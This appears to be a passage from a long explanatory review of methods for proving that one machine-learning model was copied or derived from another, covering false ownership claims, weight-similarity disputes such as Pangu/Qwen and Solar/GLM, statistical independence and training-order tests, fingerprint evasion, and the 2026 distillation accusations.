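Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features, was a more realistic target. The researchers knew neither its architecture nor its training data. They prepared their evidence using CelebA, a public collection of face images, and only two extra models. The false claims scored about 68 percent under the five schemes that use match rates, above their strictest threshold of 59. Li's watermark failed here too, with a score of 68.4 against a threshold of 56.0. Dataset inference gave a score of 0.0 when run honestly and 99.9 with the altered evidence.

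The attack takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, making the trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the ten extra models took 18 minutes each. The accuser doesn't need a good model either. A source model with 75.0 percent accuracy was enough to beat all the mixed thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3 percent accuracy.

Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has examples from the same distribution as the suspect's training set, and they leave open whether false claims would work against models trained on rare or private data. A dishonest accuser would therefore find it easier to target the maker of a general image classifier than the medical-scan company, unless they also had scans.

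### What a judge or a suspect can do

The accuser chooses the trigger set, and the judge sees only the finished set. The judge could demand a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the prescribed steps. For watermarks this achieves little, because the accuser may choose any starting inputs, including adversarial ones. For fingerprints the proof would also have to cover the training of the source model, or the accuser could manipulate the model instead, and Liu and colleagues expect this to require an overwhelming amount of computation. An accuser using dataset inference can alter the private data before the proof begins.

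Liu and colleagues think it more effective for the judge to train several independent models and reject any trigger set that matches them all. An accuser could respond by querying the judge's models through repeated disputes, building copies of them, and using the copies to design a trigger set that does not match the judge's models. The judge would therefore have to limit the number of claims or charge for them. The check also depends on dated commitments, because without them the accuser can query the suspect model and build evidence that matches only that model, which the check would not detect. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a registered date.

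The judge could also make the trigger set. With fingerprints, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, but with watermarks the judge would have to take part before every release. Having the judge make the set doesn't help with dataset inference, because the private data may already be altered, or with DAWN, whose trigger inputs come from customers' queries.

A suspect can defend against a false claim with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false claim's match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 percent and the suspect model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. The lower match rate would defeat a claim based on conferrable examples, where the mixed threshold is 57.5 percent, but not one based on Adi's watermark, where the threshold is 29.0 percent. Adversarial training also takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and an accuser can counter it by making larger changes to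 the images. Thieves use it too, to evade conferrable examples and dataset inference, so a judge learns little about guilt from finding that a suspect used it.

### FIT-Print: a fingerprint with a chosen target

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to fingerprints that don't rely on wrong answers. Some methods compare the pattern of two models' outputs on chosen inputs and treat a small distance as a sign of copying. The accuser makes the images unusually easy to classify, so that every competent model labels them correctly with high confidence and the outputs look alike. With ModelDiff, one such method, the average distance between independent models and the source model on pictures of dog breeds fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Zest, another method, held up somewhat better. The distance for independent models fell from 0.177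 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for real copies.

Shao and colleagues attribute false claims to the accuser's freedom in these tests to register whatever outputs the inputs happen to produce. Their scheme requires the owner to first choose a 256-bit target, which can form a 16-by-16 logo. The owner then alters a set of images until the source model's responses to them encode the target.

FIT-Print has two versions, FIT-ModelDiff and FIT-LIME. In FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from an original image and its altered version. The verifier measures the cosine similarity of the model's two outputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and records +1 if it is at least 0.924 and −1 otherwise. In FIT-LIME, the verifier divides an image into 256 blocks, hides random combinations of them, and estimates how much each block affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate gives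 one bit. To help the fingerprint survive in copies, the owner also optimises the images on some altered versions of the source model.

The verifier counts the bits that differ from the target and declares the suspect a copy if the error rate is at most 0.316, which allows up to 80 wrong bits out of 256. If each bit of an independent model matched with probability one half, the model would be declared a copy about once in a billion trials.

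Both versions identified all 48 reused models, including fine-tuned, pruned and extracted copies and some adapted to a new task. Neither flagged an independent model as stolen in 144 comparisons. Five older black-box methods had false accusation rates of 4.0 to 39.6 percent, with IPGuard at 30.6. However, the 144 comparisons involved only 48 models, each tested against the three source models it didn't come from. No two of the four source models shared both architecture and training data, so the experiment included no near-twins like those in the IPGuard study.

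Shao and colleagues also let a dishonest accuser optimise the images on independent models. The independent models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This may be because images optimised to produce one particular answer generally transfer less well between models than images optimised to produce any error.

The FIT-ModelDiff paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof of resistance to false claims. Its one-in-a-billion figure for false positives assumes that an accuser who has never seen a model can do no better than chance on each bit. Transferable examples are dangerous because they can break that assumption, and it appears to fail when the verifier sees only a model's top answer. In that setting, independent models got an average of 36.9 percent of the bits wrong under FIT-ModelDiff, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. If errors were independent and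 equally likely on every bit, about 3.5 percent of innocent models would fall below the threshold. The experiment found no false positives, but the safety margin is much thinner than the one-in-a-billion figure suggests. The scheme also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't yet exist.

### Accusations without a proper comparison

An honest accuser can accidentally produce evidence that also implicates unrelated models. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a test that searches for text that triggers a distinctive response from a language model and its derivatives. When the search did not include an unrelated model as a control, some of the text triggered the same response from unrelated models, causing false positives.

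Two public disputes were about similarities between models' weights. In both, the developer had released the model's weights, so the accusers had white-box access and didn't need trigger inputs. They still needed to know how similar the weights of unrelated models are.

#### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that uses only some of its parts for each input. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with four attention matrices, which are tables of weights that control how the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix of both models, which gave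 each model four sequences with one number per layer. The correlations between matching sequences averaged 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Yoon and colleagues' comparison of twelve models shows why Pangu's score is hard to interpret. Most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs of different models within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu's score was unusual, but only slightly above the top of the Qwen range. Yoon and colleagues showed that several known derivatives closely resembled their originals, which suggests that the test would catch copies, but they did not estimate how often it would wrongly flag models that weren't copied. The usual p-value for a correlation wouldn't provide that estimate, because it assumes that unrelated models have a correlation of zero.

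Unrelated models can look alike on other measures too. *TokenPrint* (2026) found an average similarity score of 0.22 between unrelated language models. Models of different sizes trained on identical data scored up to 0.51, although they shared no weights. That is not far below the 0.57 or 0.58 between a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 and other Qwen2.5 models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said its team had developed and trained the model on the company's own Ascend hardware and had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reported that the lab denied continuing the training of another company's model, and that the accusing analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it. The dispute seems to have ended without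 a public ruling or settlement. The correlation remains a reason to investigate but falls well short of proof.

#### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

The second case had a clearer outcome. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was then one of five teams in a project to develop independent Korean models, and the project was due to eliminate one team that month, Digital Today reported.

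Ko's evidence was the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent, while Sionic AI's later account gave 0.99. Neither figure is strong evidence of copying, because these weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, and any two lists of positive numbers of roughly equal size have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.8, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8) have opposite patterns but a cosine similarity of 0.92.

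Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul. It also answered a complaint about reused code, saying it had taken parts of an open-source codebase under a licence that allows this and had corrected the attribution.

Sionic AI then checked its own claim in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, using Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft had developed independently, as a control. Phi also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. Layers at different depths in Solar and GLM were almost as similar (0.940 on average) as layers at the same depth (0.950). Sionic AI then subtracted the average from each list of weights before comparing them, which removes the effect of the weights all being positive. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to 0.01, about the same as for the pairs involving Phi. INTELLECT-3, which another developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, still scored 1.00 against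 GLM.

Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion but did not say that Solar was developed independently. LayerNorm weights make up about 190,000 of Solar's 100 billion parameters, and Sionic AI concluded that they cannot show on their own whether one model was derived from another. INTELLECT-3 was easy to recognise as a derived model because fine-tuning had changed fewer than 10 percent of the LayerNorm values in most of its layers. A thief who retrained a model heavily or replaced its LayerNorm weights might leave no match with the original.

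## Tests for language models, 2024 to 2026

The accusers in the Pangu and Solar disputes measured how similar two models' weights were before anyone had established how similar the weights of unrelated models would be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to obtain that baseline from the two models alone.

### Shuffling the hidden units

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit computes a number from the layer's input, and the layer combines these numbers into its output. Reordering the units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's behavior. Which unit ends up in which position depends on the random weights the developer started from. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so a copy should have similar units in the same positions as the source model, but there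 is no reason to expect this of an independently trained model.

To run the test with 99 shuffles, the owner measures how similar the source model's weights are to the suspect's, position by position. The owner then puts the source model's hidden units in a random order, measures the similarity again, and repeats this for 99 shuffled versions. If the suspect model is independent, the real order is just one of 100 equally likely orders, so it has a one in 100 chance of being the most similar. The p-value is

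(1 + number of shuffled versions more similar to the suspect than the real one) / 100

With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 if four shuffled versions beat the real one and 0.01, the lowest possible, if none does.

This p-value is exact for any measure of similarity and any training data. It requires only that the source model's training treat all positions alike, as standard training algorithms do, so the owner doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. In the Solar case, shuffled LayerNorm weights would have been about as similar to GLM's as unshuffled ones, so the high similarity would not have counted as evidence of copying.

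An owner who checks many models needs p-values far below 0.01, and reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a quicker test, which pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether paired units tend to occupy the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is effectively random, so a standard formula gives the p-value. They then combine the results from all the layers.

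They tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Both versions of the test identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its derivative Code Llama, the shortcut gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. It did equally well on Llemma, whose developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third as many as Meta had used for Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, although Meta had trained the original Llama and Llama 2 separately.

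The shortcut also gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Llama 2-70B and Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. For two unrelated models of the same size and architecture, the p-values were 0.57 and 0.54. Miqu therefore descends from Llama 2, but Meta had released Llama 2's weights for others to build on, so descent alone is not evidence of theft. The test also does not show which of two models came first. Two developers who each fine-tune Llama 2 will have related models even if neither took anything from the other.

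#### A version that survives shuffling

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the stolen model's hidden units, which takes almost no computation and leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle this. In many current language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one from each of two sets of weights. Anyone who moves a unit apparently has to move its weights in both sets together, or the model stops working properly. The second test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree for a shuffled copy because both sets were shuffled the same way, but there is no reason to expect them to agree for independent models.

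The second test has no mathematical proof and gives no exact p-value, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and its results on the related pairs were all close to zero. It also works when the two models have different architectures. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of the copy's 32 blocks of hidden units with a block trained from scratch.

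The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. At four points during training, the second test gave scores of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. An owner who made an accusation whenever the score fell below 0.05 would have made a false one at the last point. Related pairs score so much lower that an owner can set a far stricter limit and still detect them.

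### Traces of the training order

The medical-scan company couldn't use either test, because it has no access to its competitor's weights. Several of the same researchers then developed a test that needs only queries. This test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looks for traces of the order of the source model's training data. The 2021 survey had listed this order among the secrets that a model's trainer holds, but the test works even if the order is public, as long as it was random.

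Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. The owner queries the suspect model with a random sample of the source model's training passages, records the probability it assigns to each, and calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. The correlation should be positive for a derived model and absent for an independent one, even one trained on the same passages, because its developer will have shuffled them differently. Dataset inference cannot distinguish a derived model from an independent model trained on the same passages.

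The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence grows roughly as

correlation × √(number of passages)

which gives the number of standard deviations from zero. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give one standard deviation and a p-value of about 0.16. A million passages give ten, and a p-value below 10⁻²³. The owner can reduce the number of queries about tenfold by also running the passages through an unrelated model and subtracting its scores, which corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others.

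Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. They sent 100,000 tokens to each Pythia derivative and 5 million to each OLMo derivative, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who evaded the test this way would have a worse model. They also found evidence that one widely used Pythia model was trained on data that still contained duplicates, not the deduplicated version its documentation describes (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

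The test needs many more query tokens when the suspect model has been trained much further. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, detecting the original order took 64 million tokens of queries. For a newer version trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, bringing the p-value below 10⁻⁴ took 256 million. Many commercial services return only text, without probabilities, but the researchers still got low p-values by estimating each probability from the suspect model's answers, even with one query per estimate.

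The exact p-value also depends on the accuser reporting the order honestly. An accuser could query the suspect model first, sort the passages by its scores and present the result as a training log. A judge would need a commitment to the order dated before the suspect model's release, like the one Liu and colleagues required for trigger sets. The judge would also have to see some of the data, which many developers are reluctant to reveal. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

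A related method is meant to identify a text's source model from the text alone. The owner repeats the last part of the source model's training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the suspect text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values of 0.06 or higher.

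### Stemma: inherited wrong answers

Many owners have no usable record of their training order. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead uses a model's answers to exam questions, an approach similar to the conferrable examples of 2019. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which makes its outputs hard to compare. Multiple-choice questions limit each output to one of four options, which gives a language model something like the decision boundaries that IPGuard used.

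The owner starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and gives each to the source model four times with the options in different positions. The owner keeps a question if the source model chooses the same wrong option more than half the time and, on average, scores that option at least as high as any other. Questions on which an unrelated model makes the same mistake at least half the time are discarded. The owner then ranks the remaining questions, placing higher those where the source model is more confident in its mistake and the unrelated model makes it less often, and uses the top 40 as the fingerprint. Testing a suspect model takes 160 queries, and the score is the share of answers that match the source model's usual mistake.

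For example, on 40 random questions, the fine-tuned chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the original's answers on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched them on 21. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with four earlier black-box methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from 56 public models. LLMmap learns to recognise models from their responses to selected questions, and LLMPrint uses optimised prompts to reveal which of two words a model is more likely to produce. Model Provenance Testing measures how often two models predict the same next token, and ZeroPrint measures how responses change when the meaning of a prompt changes slightly.

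| Method | Area under the curve | Related pairs detected at a 1 percent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Much of this gap comes from prompt format. Half of the source models were base models, which take plain text, while most suspects were chat models, which wrap each prompt in extra formatting. When the researchers used plain text throughout, Model Provenance Testing reached an area under the curve of 0.988, slightly better than Stemma's 0.965. At a 1 percent false positive rate, Stemma still detected more related pairs, 89.8 percent compared with 81.6 percent for the best other method. A real owner often can't control the format, so Stemma's tolerance of format differences is useful, but its underlying signal isn't much stronger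 than that of the best earlier method.

Stemma gives no p-value. A 1 percent false positive rate means about seven false accusations among the 672 unrelated pairs. That rate depends on a threshold fitted to the test pairs, but an owner in a dispute has to choose the threshold beforehand. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

### Thieves who know the test

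Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against a thief who tries to evade it, and they acknowledge that someone could change how a stolen model answers MMLU questions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied such evasion in ten other schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Their thief has the stolen weights, offers the model through a public online service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret queries. They measured the thief's success as the share of those queries that no longer identified the model.

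The paper calls all ten schemes fingerprints, but eight require the owner to change the model before release, which makes them watermarks in the sense used here. Seven of these check whether the model repeats a memorised answer. Evasion succeeded on 94 percent of queries for EditMF and on every query for the other six. Several had a second weakness, in that the model assigned the memorised answer a suspiciously high probability. The eighth watermark leaves a statistical pattern in the model's ordinary text, which a thief can partly learn, and evasion succeeded on 65 percent of its queries.

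The two true fingerprints, RoFL and ProFLingo, use optimised text that looks like gibberish. A thief can recognise such queries, and evasion succeeded every time while leaving the service nearly as useful to ordinary customers. Stemma's exam questions look more natural, but they come from a public collection that a thief can also download.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for TrFP, a fingerprint that requires white-box access. A language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and each layer changes the list. For 200 private texts, TrFP records how much each layer changes the list, how this amount differs from the layer before, and how far the list has moved in total. These are all lengths, so shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect them. On the same seven model families as the Stemma study, TrFP correctly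 classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs with a similarity threshold of 0.5.

Three earlier methods, which compare the lists directly, wrongly flagged most of the unrelated pairs at the same threshold, and one of them, REEF, flagged every pair. Tang and colleagues found that the usual similarity measure can give 0.976 for two sets of random numbers when the lists are long and there are few samples. Correcting the formula reduced this to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69, probably because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways.

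The researchers then simulated a thief who knows exactly how TrFP works and fine-tunes the stolen model to lower its similarity score. The score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the thief's own test texts, but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's private texts. Stronger attacks mainly damaged the model. The experiment covered two models, and a thief who learned which texts the owner uses could presumably lower the score on those too. TrFP distinguished related from unrelated models with all five text collections tested, so the owner can choose new texts for each dispute.

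In the study by Nasery and colleagues, the thieves didn't know the owner's queries, but they controlled the service and could filter its inputs and outputs. White-box access gives an investigator more information about the model and also lets them avoid such filters by running the model directly from its weights.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Zhu and colleagues define independence by the models' random starting weights, so their tests count a distilled model as independent even if all its training examples came from the source model. Stemma's benchmark includes distilled models, but pairs each with the base model its developer started from, not with the model whose answers it was trained on. For example, a version of Mistral-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 counts as a relative of Mistral. The training-order test might detect distillation, since text from a model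 carries faint traces of its training order, but the main experiments with it used models built from the source model's weights.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based the accusation on account and traffic records, including internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and on reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

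Anthropic didn't report any test on the accused companies' models. It mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", but uses the term for recognising suspicious patterns in customers' requests. If its account is accurate, the records are strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but weaker evidence of how they used those answers. The records don't show how much any released model learned from Claude. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it was published.

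The US government made similar accusations in an April White House memo to federal agencies, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. It also links particular models, stating for instance that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Traffic records alone can't establish such claims about training, and the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot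 don't explain how the agencies reached them.

The dates in the entry on DeepSeek also conflict. According to the entry, DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of the models listed is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the list may combine several periods. A reliable test for distillation would let outsiders check such claims against the models.

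Proof of distillation might not establish copyright infringement. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright requires a human author, so Claude's answers may have no protection, and that copyright doesn't cover how a system behaves. Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Account records are direct evidence of that, whether or not a test could find traces of Claude in the models.
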